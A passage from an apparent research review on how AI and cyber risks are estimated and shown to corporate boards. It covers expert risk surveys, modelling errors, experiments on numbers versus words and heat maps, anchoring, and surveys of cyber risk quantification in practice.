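*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) drew on far more respondents, with 272 experts assessing 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100bn in losses. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing such harm.

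The highest figure, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4. Unlike the worm study's wider interval, this one measures how precisely the panel's answers estimate the average opinion of experts like these. It would shrink if more people answered, however much they disagreed. If 100 people had answered, an interval of that width would imply that individual answers typically lay about 24 percentage points from the average. A dashboard that printed "16.9 to 26.4 per cent" would encourage readers to mistake a precise estimate of average opinion for knowledge of the risk.

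Even in a large panel, experts may interpret the question differently. The scale puts a million deaths and $100bn at the same level of harm, which implies $100,000 a death. At the $10m a life that government economists might use, a million deaths would count as $10tn. Saeri and colleagues accept that their levels may not match across types of harm, and that experts may have pictured different routes to the same level. An expert thinking of a single disaster would find $100bn enormous, but one adding up many small frauds would reach it if AI raised cybercrime losses by only 4 per cent for five years, using GovAI's figure of $500bn a year.

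### Errors that more data won't reveal

Some errors come from the structure of the models, so better estimates of the inputs won't remove them. The workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper considered several, including the assumption that the parts of a model vary independently. Most current models rely on this assumption, usually without justification. Suppose an attack has five steps and a group has a 50 per cent chance of passing each. If the steps are independent, the group passes all five about 3 per cent of the time. But if a single skill determines the result, so that a group with it passes every step and a group without it fails every step, the attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time. That is 16 times as often, even though the chance of passing each step is still 50 per cent.

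A modeller can guard against this by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In the example, the answers would be 50 per cent for the first step and 100 per cent for the rest. Murray and colleagues ask their experts in roughly this way, but the experts have to account for the links between steps mentally. Modelling every link separately soon becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs form 45.

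Missing scenarios usually make a total too low, and Murray and colleagues often narrowed the scenarios they did include to make them easier to estimate. Multiplying a baseline by AI uplift also misses attacks that nobody carries out today. If no amateur hacker has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, so the estimate is zero however large the uplift.

Such totals cannot safely be called lower bounds, because they also leave out improvements in defences. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Halstead and Righetti think this assumption holds for a few weeks or months after a capable model appears, while users are still installing fixes for newly found flaws. After that, software companies can use the same AI to remove flaws before they release a product, and either side could have the advantage.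 A yearly estimate that assumes the conditions of the first few months last all year could therefore be too high.

Past data are of limited help with these problems. A modeller could run a model on an earlier year and compare its output with reported losses, but the reports differ so much that the model might match one source and miss another. Jackson and colleagues add that the comparison will get harder as criminals and defenders work AI into everything they do. Researchers will no longer know what attacks without AI would have looked like, so they will lack a baseline for measuring AI's contribution.

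### Ask for the total, or build it from parts?

Given these gaps, researchers could skip the model, describe the AI system to experts and ask how much damage they expect. Critics of models built from separate estimates favour this approach, and they have a good argument. Suppose nine experts agree on the number of criminal groups, the success rate and the cost of an attack, but their estimates of yearly damage still differ tenfold. They must disagree about something the modellers didn't ask, such as whether profitable attacks will attract more criminals, or whether heavy losses will lead firms to improve their security. Multiplying the agreed figures hides this dispute and relies on a formula the experts may not accept. An expert who estimates the total directly can at least allow for such effects.

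Defenders of models that build a total from narrower estimates reply that people who disagree about a total may be answering different questions. One expert may be picturing amateurs with a chatbot while another pictures a state's intelligence service. Narrower questions reduce this confusion, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the facts. A total alone also doesn't show what to fix. A model showing that most attacks fail when the intruder tries to move from one computer to the next can help a company decide where to spend its money, even if the total is badly wrong.

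In the research that Halstead and Righetti review, splitting a question into parts has sometimes produced more accurate estimates, but simple models generally predict as well as complex ones or better, especially when data are sparse. This favours splitting a question into a few parts rather than dozens.

In their own survey, respondents' estimates of the chance of a $10bn worm fitted the historical record reasonably well, but their dollar estimates didn't. Experts may be able to judge the chance of a clearly described event even if they are poor at averaging over every possible size of loss. It is therefore sensible to ask for both kinds of estimate. When the two results differ by a factor of six, as they did for the worm experts, the decision-maker should see both, because the gap is a better indication of how much is known than either number.

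### What insurers' caution reveals

Insurers' models have the same problems, even though insurers have more reason than most to get these figures right, because they lose money when the figures are wrong. In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's described three versions of a hypothetical worm resembling WannaCry, with estimated losses of $85bn to $193bn. Halstead and Righetti couldn't work out how Lloyd's had estimated the losses from business interruption, which account for most of the total. They also found that Lloyd's assumed a loss of about $2,600 per infected computer, while their own estimates from the 2017 attacks ranged from $4,000 to $17,000.

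More recently, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. An insurer that adopts one would rather not cover the risk at current premiums, but it doesn't necessarily expect large losses.

If an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $10m loss from AI, its expected annual loss is $100m, whether or not the clients' losses are related. If they are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20, so it can set a price and hold enough money in reserve. But if all the clients use the same AI model, and the losses come when that model fails, nobody claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 do, at a cost of $10bn. An insurer could therefore agree with a dashboard that showed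 $100m and still refuse the business because all the claims would come at once.

Insurance prices would be only slightly more informative. A premium covers expected claims plus running costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, and an outsider can't easily separate them. The price of a policy that pays at most $5m doesn't show how likely a $500m loss is, and no ordinary policy's price includes harm to people who have no claim on the insured company. The insurers' caution fits the view that shared failures and extreme losses are the least understood part of AI risk, but it doesn't show whether a particular estimate is too high or too low.

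### Which decisions the estimates can support

An uncertain estimate is good enough for a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. For example, the superforecasters' interval for a large worm without further AI progress is $110m to $7.8bn a year. A public programme that cost $10m a year and halved that risk would save at least $55m a year, so it would be worth having anywhere in the interval. If the programme cost $500m a year, it would save between $55m and $3.9bn, so whether it was worth having would depend on where in the interval the true value lay.

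Rankings of safeguards can also be correct even when the totals contain large errors, and Murray and colleagues see such relative judgements as the main present use of their results. But a ranking is reliable only if the error affects both options alike. To choose between a safeguard against ransomware and one against worms, a board would need both totals, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten.

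It may not be possible even to rank policies by how much they reduce risk. Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare the unrestricted release of a dangerous model with two alternatives: keeping it behind safeguards, or releasing it after giving trusted defenders a four-month head start. The median respondents thought that each alternative would reduce the risk of a $10bn worm. But respondents differed widely over how much, and they reached no consensus on which was better.

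The estimates are least useful for showing that a risk falls below a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator allowed at most $150m a year of damage from the ransomware attacks on small firms that Murray and colleagues modelled. The baseline estimate, which excludes any damage added by AI, would fall below that limit using Sophos's 2025 figure for recovery costs but exceed it using the 2024 figure.

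## Do numbers mislead decision-makers more than words or colours do?

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a planned landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote those words meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought they meant the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to show how a vague phrase can mislead a decision-maker.

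A figure of 30 per cent would have prevented that misunderstanding. Critics of numbers fear a different misunderstanding, in which the president mistakes the generals' hunch for a calculation. A board choosing a dashboard has to weigh the same two errors, because the usual alternative to a dollar figure is a colour or a phrase. Researchers have compared numbers, words and colours in national security, forecasting and flood planning, and have studied how numbers influence judges and negotiators. Applying their findings to AI dashboards means extrapolating from other fields.

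### How officials reacted to numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied national security officials to test the critics' fear that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If they do, readers given percentages instead of words might support risky plans more readily, or they might like promising plans more and poor plans less. They might also see less need to gather information before deciding.

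In August 2015 the researchers tested these predictions on 407 people taking two advanced military courses, 208 at the National War College and 199 at Air University. About 62 per cent were active-duty US officers with the rank of lieutenant colonel, colonel or the naval equivalent. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from the State Department, the intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Another 1,458 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

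Participants read short fictional plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The Air University group read only the rescue plan. In its middling version, analysts put the chance that the hostages were at the suspected site at 65 per cent and, if they were, the chance of getting them out alive at 80 per cent. They put the chance of American casualties at 50 per cent and of civilian casualties at 35 per cent. Other participants, chosen at random, read "likely", "very likely", "even chance" and "unlikely" in place of these percentages. The numerical and verbal versions both included a warning that the judgements were subjective and the information incomplete. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the plan and for waiting to learn more.

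| Change in support when percentages replaced words | War College officials | Air University officials | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue, middling version | −0.92 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| Hostage rescue, all versions | −0.32 | not asked | −0.74 |
| Drone strike, all versions | −0.08 | not asked | −0.35 |
| Aid to local forces, all versions | +0.09 | not asked | −0.26 |
| All plans | −0.10 | not asked | −0.45 |

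In the War College column, only the fall of 0.92 was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. All the changes in the other two columns were significant.

The critics' predictions failed. Percentages did not reliably raise support for any kind of plan, and they did not strengthen reactions in both directions, which would have raised support for promising plans. Among online participants, percentages lowered support by 0.75 points for middling plans, 0.39 for poor ones and 0.16 for promising ones. Air University officials who read percentages were also more inclined to wait for more information, with an average rating of 4.11, against 3.14 for those who did not.

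For officials, though, almost all the evidence comes from the middling rescue plan. War College students hardly changed their minds about the drone strike or the aid, so the experiment doesn't show that numbers make senior officials more cautious in general.

The two versions may also have meant different things to their readers. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into seven equal bands and replaced each word with a figure near the middle of its band, so "unlikely" became 35 per cent. But an earlier review they cite found that people usually read "unlikely" as 16 per cent, "likely" as 69 and "very likely" as 85. A reader with those meanings in mind would have seen a 59 per cent chance of a successful rescue and a 16 per cent chance of civilian casualties, compared with 52 and 35 per cent in the numerical version. Participants saw the words in order on a scale,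 however, which may have narrowed the gap.

This makes it less certain that numbers themselves make people careful, but it does little to weaken the practical case for using them. If analysts write "unlikely" when they mean 35 per cent, their readers may back a mission that is riskier than it sounds.

More caution isn't always better, either, because a commander should sometimes act on incomplete information, and the plans had no right answer. Friedman and colleagues couldn't tell whether percentages made readers weigh the risks more carefully or just made them reluctant to base a decision on numbers. Confusion seems an unlikely explanation, since participants who read percentages felt slightly more confident in their judgement, though that difference could be due to chance.

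Even with these doubts, the results weaken both the critics' case and Kovrr's promise of more confident boards, because the officials who read numbers became no bolder and some became more hesitant.

### How people did when they had to produce the numbers

The critics also worried that people think about uncertainty in words, so that putting it into numbers is like working in a second language. Friedman and colleagues tested this on the War College officials and another 1,561 online participants. Each answered 35 questions, either with percentages or by choosing from seven phrases that ran from "remote" to "almost certain". Thirty questions were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. The other five asked for forecasts, such as whether Syria's President Assad would be dead or out of the country within six months.

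The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who gives 90 per cent to a statement scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. To make the comparison fair, the researchers converted the percentages and the words to the same seven values for each question.

The average error of people who used percentages was higher than that of people who used words, by 14 per cent among officials and 11 per cent among online participants. The cause appears to be overconfidence, because officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50 per cent when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. The gap between the two groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the error these more extreme answers added.

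The size of the effect depends on how the words are scored. When Friedman and colleagues scored them by their usual meanings instead of by equal bands, the gap shrank to 6 per cent among officials and 4 per cent among online participants. Most of the gap came from the weakest participants, and there was no significant difference among those who scored better than the median. The researchers suspect the effect would be smaller among professional analysts, because training can make them less overconfident.

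The answer scale may also explain part of the difference. A person who writes a number has to choose between values such as 88 and 99 per cent, which "almost certain" would cover.

Such overconfidence could make a dollar-based dashboard wrong before any director sees it. In the data-leak example, the analysts were 90 per cent confident that a leak would cost between $0.2m and $20m. Suppose they should have been only 70 per cent confident in that range. With the same median and lognormal shape, the mean cost of a leak would be about $24m instead of $5.3m, and the expected annual loss would be $4.7m instead of $1.1m. The experiment used yes-or-no questions, not cost ranges, so it doesn't show that analysts would make this particular mistake. But if they did, even a cautious reader couldn't detect it from the dashboard.

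### How much information words and colours lose

Coarse categories have a drawback too, because they make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured this effect with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. The forecasters gave percentages, and the researchers rounded each one to the middle of a broader band and calculated how much the error grew.

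Rounding forecasts to the midpoints of three equal bands turns both 68 per cent and 99 per cent into 83 per cent. If the event then happens, rounding raises the squared error of the 99 per cent forecast from 0.0001 to 0.028.

| Average increase in error after rounding to | Untrained individuals | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equal bands | 0.5% | 3.3% | 40% |
| Three bands | 5.9% | 17.8% | 236% |
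| Two bands | 15% | 48.6% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages look large partly because their errors were so small, and partly because a few questions raise the averages. On the median question, rounding to three bands raised their error by 55 per cent.

Across all forecasters, three bands raised the average error by about 12 per cent. A heat map that sorts likelihoods into red, amber and green would lose a similar amount of accuracy if the people who made it forecast as well as these forecasters did. Seven bands raised most forecasters' error very little. The results therefore support using more than three bands, but they don't show that anyone can tell $1.1m from $1.3m. When free to choose their own numbers, the forecasters gave a multiple of five per cent about three-quarters of the time.

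The rounding also understated how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are put into words, because the researchers knew exactly which band each forecast fell into and used its midpoint. Kennedy was not told what range of probabilities "a fair chance" meant.

This does not necessarily contradict the experiment with the officials, where people who answered in words were more accurate than those who used numbers. Tournament forecasters volunteered, made at least 25 forecasts a year and learned how accurate they had been, while the officials and online participants answered a long list of questions in one sitting. Nobody assigned the tournament forecasters to use words, so their results show how much accuracy good numerical forecasts lose when rounded, but not whether people think better in numbers.

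The analysts who produce an AI dashboard may resemble the survey participants more than the tournament forecasters. Tournament forecasts could be checked after 76 days on average, but a company that expects one data leak every five years will wait a long time to learn whether its estimate was accurate.

### The pull of a number already seen

The officials were weighing estimates that analysts had prepared for them, but anchoring raises the worry that a number can influence people's judgements even when they know it is worthless. In a demonstration that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of United Nations members than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent for those who saw 10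 and 45 per cent for those who saw 65.

Fifty years of further experiments have mostly confirmed the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that estimates made after a high anchor were on average 0.825 standard deviations higher than those made after a low one. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person shown the high anchor would give a higher estimate than about 80 per cent of people shown the low one. The effect stayed large after the analysis allowed for journals' preference for positive results. It varied widely between experiments, and it was weak or absent when people saw a number but did not have to compare anything with it.

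That exception is little reassurance about dashboards. A director deciding whether to spend $400,000 on a safeguard has to compare that price with the dashboard's dollar figure, which is close to what participants do in the experiments where anchoring is strong. But experiments on what people will pay or accept for goods suggest a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported, so anchoring may affect money decisions less than the average of 0.825 implies.

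Experience doesn't reliably protect people from being swayed by numbers. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a study in which Englich and Mussweiler (2001) gave a criminal case to trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average. The sentence the prosecutor demanded influenced the sentence the judges chose, even though judges have good reason to discount the demand because a prosecutor wants a long sentence.

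Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues later combined the results of many such experiments on legal decisions. They concluded that anchoring affects these decisions and that its strength seems to depend partly on the situation, according to Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*.

A company can't solve the problem by choosing directors who resist anchors, because nobody has a reliable way to identify them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures of a person's susceptibility were too unreliable to use.

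Exact figures can influence people more than round ones. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier price experiment in which an opening offer of €121.63 had a stronger effect than one of €125, which had a stronger effect than one of €120. But almost all of the 49 studies with this kind of result used amateurs, according to the Program on Negotiation's *When Forming First Offers, Take Precision into Account*.

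Loschelder and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,320 amateurs and experts in property, jewellery, cars and recruitment. One of them compared 230 novices with 223 estate agents. Each increase in precision made the opening offer a stronger anchor for amateurs. Some precision also strengthened it for experts, but too much weakened it because they took a very exact price as a sign of incompetence. High precision no longer weakened the anchor when the person making the offer gave reasons that made them seem competent.

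These experts were judging goods or salaries they dealt with for a living. Few directors know as much about what an AI failure costs, so they may react more like the amateurs. If so, a figure like the $55,884 in Enríquez's example would influence them more than "roughly $60,000", even though both rest on the same evidence. A specialist might find the extra digits suspicious, but several pages explaining the method could remove that suspicion without improving the estimate.

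Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a risk figure contains some information, so a director who knows nothing about data leaks should move their estimate towards an analyst's $1.1m. The figure distorts the decision only if the director moves further than the evidence justifies. An experiment with a meaningless number can't measure that, because any movement towards such a number is unjustified.

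Replacing the dollar figure with an amber square wouldn't remove every anchor from the meeting, either. The only number left might be the $400,000 that the security team or its supplier is asking for.

### How heat maps merge and misorder risks

A heat map has to turn a continuous range of chances and costs into a few squares. Suppose a company sorts yearly likelihood into three bands (below 10 per cent, 10 to 50 per cent, and above 50 per cent) and cost into three more (below $1m, $1m to $10m, and above $10m). It colours the middle square amber, and the square for the same cost but a lower likelihood green. Three invented AI risks would then look like this:

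| Risk | Chance in a year | Cost | Colour | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaks customer data | 9% | $9m | Green | $810,000 |
| Chatbot promises refunds in error | 11% | $1.2m | Amber | $132,000 |
| Coding tool takes down the online shop | 45% | $9m | Amber | $4.05m |

The refund and shop risks share a square, although one has about 30 times the expected loss of the other. The data leak is green, but its expected loss is six times that of the amber refund risk. A director who trusted the colours would spend money on the refunds before the data leak.

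Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Users may also disagree about which category a risk belongs in, so two people can give the same risk opposite ratings.

Risk matrices can underrate frequent small losses. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated on a US military matrix. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top likelihood rating, but the matrix treats an ounce as negligible, so it ranks the ten-pound leak higher even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. A matrix could likewise underrate an AI system's mistake that costs little but happens thousands of times a day.

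Cox also warned that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when severe events are rare and mild ones common. For example, likelihood and severity might each be scored from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A two-by-two matrix that divides each scale at 0.5 rates a risk "medium" if one score is high and "low" if neither is. A medium risk might have scores of 0.6 and 0.15, whose product is 0.09, while a low risk might have scores of 0.4 and 0.35, whose product is 0.14. Every medium risk in this example is smaller than every low one, so anyone who follows the matrix will always choose wrongly between them, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

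This pattern is plausible in practice because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes those events rare. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox accepts that matrices can be very useful when the more severe events are also the more likely ones.

Risk matrices have performed better on real data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, placed 12 infections from Canadian blood transfusions on a matrix. Severe infections were indeed rarer, and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But every "medium" risk was larger than every "low" one. The matrix ranked risks wrongly only when the researchers added hypothetical infections that fitted the general pattern of the data. They advise organisations to keep using matrices, but as one input to decisions rather than the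 deciding factor.

The 12 infections in the study included no high or very high risks, so the study couldn't test the part of the matrix that matters most to a board. The comparison is also less solid than one based on recorded losses, because its measure of risk depends on the researchers' own severity scores.

### What people make of a heat map

A display with logical faults might still help if people understood it better than the alternatives. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested this in two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public (*How People Understand Risk Matrices*, 2021). Participants compared flood risks shown either in a matrix or in a short paragraph of text. Each step up the likelihood scale meant a risk was about five times as likely, which is typical of matrices and easy to forget.

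In the first experiment, people answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, such as which flood defence had reduced a likelihood the most. Those with a standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and those with text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Those with a matrix whose squares grew larger towards the high-risk corner got 7.8, a small but statistically significant improvement on text.

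Changing the numbers on the axes helped far more. In the second experiment, some participants saw the five levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the labels that showed the real steps. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels.

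People's preferences were a poor guide to which labels helped them understand. The more informative labels helped, but 35 per cent of people preferred them, while 42 per cent preferred the labels 1 to 5.

These experiments show that numbers can help readers even inside a heat map. No participant saw a dollar figure, so the results don't show that one works better than a heat map. Sutherland and colleagues also concede that labels such as 625 could make a rough assessment look more exact than it is. Participants who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard matrix, so a board that has used one for years may have less trouble than the public did.

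Colour can also bias choices. The same research group ran two further randomised studies. Its leaflet, the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, reports that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. In the invented company above, cutting the likelihood of the refund risk from 11 to 9 per cent would save $24,000 and turn the risk green. Cutting the shop's risk from 45 to 15 per cent would save $2.7m a year but leave it amber. A board that wants fewer amber squares therefore has a reason to choose the smaller saving.

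Highly numerate people showed the bias most, so a finance director may be no less prone to it than anyone else. But the evidence is preliminary. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), whose conclusion is quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, did not find the effect consistently across risks with different levels of impact. They suggest removing colour where the aim is to inform people and keeping it where the aim is to prompt action at a set level.

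Shading may also affect how people judge risk. In one experiment, people underestimated the danger from a wildfire when a map showed risk levels by varying the transparency of a colour. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) followed up that experiment and found evidence that people read darker areas as riskier. A dashboard designer could therefore make an AI risk seem more or less serious by changing the shading, without changing the estimates.

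### From a list of chances to a sum of money

The officials who read percentages saw a separate chance for each thing that could go wrong, so they could see that the rescue had a 50 per cent chance of American casualties even if they liked its other odds. A figure of "$1.1m a year" doesn't show these chances separately, and the experiment gives no evidence that a single sum makes people careful.

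A few points from the leak's loss exceedance curve, such as the 1 per cent chance of losing more than $20m, would be closer than the average to what the officials read in the experiment. The experiment therefore supports showing these chances more than showing the average alone. But most of the percentages in it were between 35 and 95, and people may handle a 1 per cent chance much less well.

Boards also decide differently from the survey participants, who worked alone on short invented cases and had nothing to lose. Directors can question the analyst, argue with one another and ask for the figure again next quarter. Discussion could expose a bad assumption, but it could also make directors less willing to move away from the first number mentioned. A figure reported every quarter may come to seem well established merely because everyone has seen it before.

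## How do boards and AI developers use quantified risk today?

Cyber risk is the closest guide to how boards might use an AI dashboard, because security teams were giving boards dollar figures for it years before vendors offered them for AI. Many boards make only one decision about cyber risk, which is how much to spend on it. Eleven of the 18 senior people from large UK organisations interviewed for *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) described their boards this way. Participants in the experiments, by contrast, had to judge every risk they were shown.

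### What reaches the board

The 18 interviewees were six executives, five heads of security, four non-executive directors and three consultants. Non-executive directors are part-time board members who oversee the people running the company. The interviews took place in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Security information usually passed through several people before the board saw it. In most of these organisations, the head of security reported to the head of IT, and a risk or audit committee did the detailed questioning. One head of security never spoke to the board, so the chief financial officer presented the material and brought back the board's questions. Boards mainly received the results of audits and penetration tests (in which hired testers try to break in), lessons from crisis exercises, and comparisons with other companies. Estimates of financial losses were not among the main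 items.

Directors also had little time. One non-executive said they had 16 hours a year to oversee an entire company. Another described a two-minute agenda item on security in which the board sees a chart of what is improving and what is getting worse, hears what the remedy costs, and endorses the budget. A dollar-based dashboard would fit into those two minutes and would be directly relevant to the board's only decision in that item, whether to endorse the budget.

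Heads of security had more influence over these discussions than their rank suggests. Some non-executives knew little about technology and avoided asking basic questions for fear of embarrassment. Heads of security could therefore largely choose what to report, and some even trained the board to question them. One told the board, "I need less money", and asked for tougher questions instead. Non-executives who understood the subject could reduce this influence. One found that executives began sending more technical people to board meetings.

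Dollar figures might help directors in the same way. One consultant thought boards did not understand how a cyber incident would affect them, and that quantifying the impact would help. A director who can't challenge a firewall setting may well challenge an estimated $20m loss. But the estimate would come from the security team that is asking for the budget, and a director who is afraid to ask about firewalls may also be afraid to ask about probability distributions.

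The researchers found their first interviewees through advisers to a programme part-funded by the UK's cyber security agency, so these leaders may be more interested in security than most. Eighteen interviews are also too few to show how common any of this is.

### Why many risk managers keep the heat map

In *Enterprise risk management*, Romanosky and Petrun Sayers (2023) studied how staff collect a company's legal, financial, cyber and other risks into one list for its leaders. They interviewed 20 senior risk managers in 2019 and 2020. Most of the managers presented these risks to leaders on slides, as a heat map or similar grid.

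Companies calculated the scores behind the colours in different ways. They rated each risk on several measures, such as financial loss, reputation and safety, and then combined the ratings. One company used the highest rating and another used the average, so a risk rated 2, 5 and 2 would score 5 at the first and 3 at the second. Senior leaders could also change the ranking afterwards. This surprised Romanosky and Petrun Sayers because it adds another layer of opinion, though they accept that arguing over the ranking might sometimes correct a mistake.

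They also asked whether the demand for data was creating a false sense of precision. They could not test this because they did not compare estimates with later losses, but several risk managers shared the worry. One said that too much detail could imply "a level of accuracy that may not be reflective of reality".

Another said the company did not put impacts into dollars because nobody knew how to, and that its board wanted "better story telling". A third recalled three years of demands for metrics that no one understood, when the board only wanted "to see changes from red to green". The Winton Centre's experiments suggest that preferring colour changes can lead people to choose the wrong safeguard.

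Some of the risk managers did find numbers useful for dividing up a budget or deciding how much insurance to buy. Broad bands also caused trouble at one company, which struggled to find safeguards that would move a risk out of its $10m to $100m loss range.

These accounts of what boards want come from people who report to boards, and other research suggests otherwise. Opdenbusch and colleagues cite a study by Abraham and colleagues of 45 leaders in US healthcare, who said their boards were muddling through and longed for estimates of what cyber risks might cost.

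For *Cyber threat*, Crotty and Daniel (2022) interviewed 16 senior practitioners from financial firms and their advisers. All of them worked for organisations that used risk matrices (heat maps), even though boards in finance already use dollar measures such as value at risk. Some of the organisations also used quantitative methods to decide how much capital to allocate to cyber risk. The practitioners distrusted relying on either method alone. A matrix could show a "sea of green" while exceptions to security policy piled up unseen, and a quantitative model could produce plenty of analysis that people followed blindly. The practitioners knew the weaknesses of their matrices, but their organisations made little effort to explain those weaknesses to decision-makers.

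### Adoption, satisfaction and changed decisions

Surveys cover more companies, but they mostly record what security staff think of their own programmes. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 227 IT and security leaders between April and June 2023 for *Cyber Risk Quantification (CRQ)*. All worked for organisations that had adopted cyber risk quantification, were adopting it or planned to, so the survey left out companies that had considered it and rejected it.

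The FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2026) draws on an April 2026 survey of 400 people, which excluded anyone whose organisation had no cyber risk management. The companies GuidePoint Security and SAFE sponsored the report, and the institute promotes FAIR. Gartner (2023) also published figures on the results of quantification in a March press release, but did not state the sample.

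| Kind of evidence | What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Their organisation uses FAIR | 27% | FAIR Institute, 2026 |
| Adoption | Their board uses cyber risk information | 63% | FAIR Institute, 2026 |
| Satisfaction | Quantification has brought some benefit | 97% of adopters | Gartner, 2023 survey |
| Satisfaction | The board or leadership has more confidence in the security team | 52% of adopters | Gartner, 2023 survey |
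| Satisfaction | The team has gained credibility or raised awareness of risk | 62% of adopters | Gartner, March 2023 |
| Action | Managers are easier to persuade to fix problems | 51% of adopters | Gartner, 2023 survey |
| Action | Risk fell, money was saved or a decision was influenced | 36% of adopters | Gartner, March 2023 |

The 36 per cent figure is the most direct evidence here that quantification changes decisions. But it combines three kinds of result, so the share of adopters who saw a decision change may be smaller, and adopters were judging their own work. Gartner's *Benchmarking Cyber-Risk Quantification* (2022) reports a similar problem in an earlier Gartner survey of 51 adopters, more than half of whom struggled to use quantification to prompt action as well as awareness.

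More encouragingly, the FAIR Institute reports that 76 per cent of organisations are effective at turning risk assessments into business decisions. This figure is also self-rated, and it covers every kind of risk assessment, including heat maps. None of these surveys compares the decision a board made after seeing a quantified risk estimate with the one it would have made without it.

Security teams may also misjudge how their boards feel. Gartner (2025) surveyed 330 non-executive directors in April and May 2025 and found that only 10 per cent were strongly confident in the value of their company's cybersecurity spending. This is consistent with the 52 per cent of adopters who saw confidence rise, since the questions differ and confidence can rise but still be low. A Gartner analyst said dashboards "can confuse rather than reassure", but the published results don't compare boards with and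 without them. In the 2023 survey, 49 per cent of respondents said stakeholders struggled to understand the analyses, and 34 per cent said stakeholders distrusted the subjective methods. Some of that distrust may be healthy, given how much judgement goes into the figures.

Some percentages about boards are based on very few people. IT Brew (2026) reported that 53 per cent of board respondents thought reporting on evolving threats needed improvement. The figure appears to come from a survey of 17 directors by the research firm IANS, described in *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks*, in which case it represents nine people.

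The FAIR Institute's survey is much larger, but its self-ratings are unstable. The share of respondents who called their programme's maturity "very high" fell from 43 per cent in 2025 to 11 per cent in 2026. The institute calls this a realistic recalibration. Companies are unlikely to have lost that much ability in a year, so either different people answered or respondents judged their programmes more strictly. The same problem could affect the reported rise in boards' use of cyber risk data, from less than half of organisations to 63 per cent.

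In a rough comparison from the same survey, 52 per cent of respondents who called their use of FAIR very successful said risk management had helped to reduce risk, against 35 per cent of all respondents. People who consider a programme very successful would probably credit it with more, whatever its real effect. In both groups, 29 per cent reported better spending and budget justification, where a dollar figure ought to help most.

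Few respondents had the records to check their figures. Only 16 per cent said their organisation regularly used loss data, although 57 per cent said it used incident response records. Yet 90 per cent of organisations with fully quantitative methods expressed cyber risk in money.

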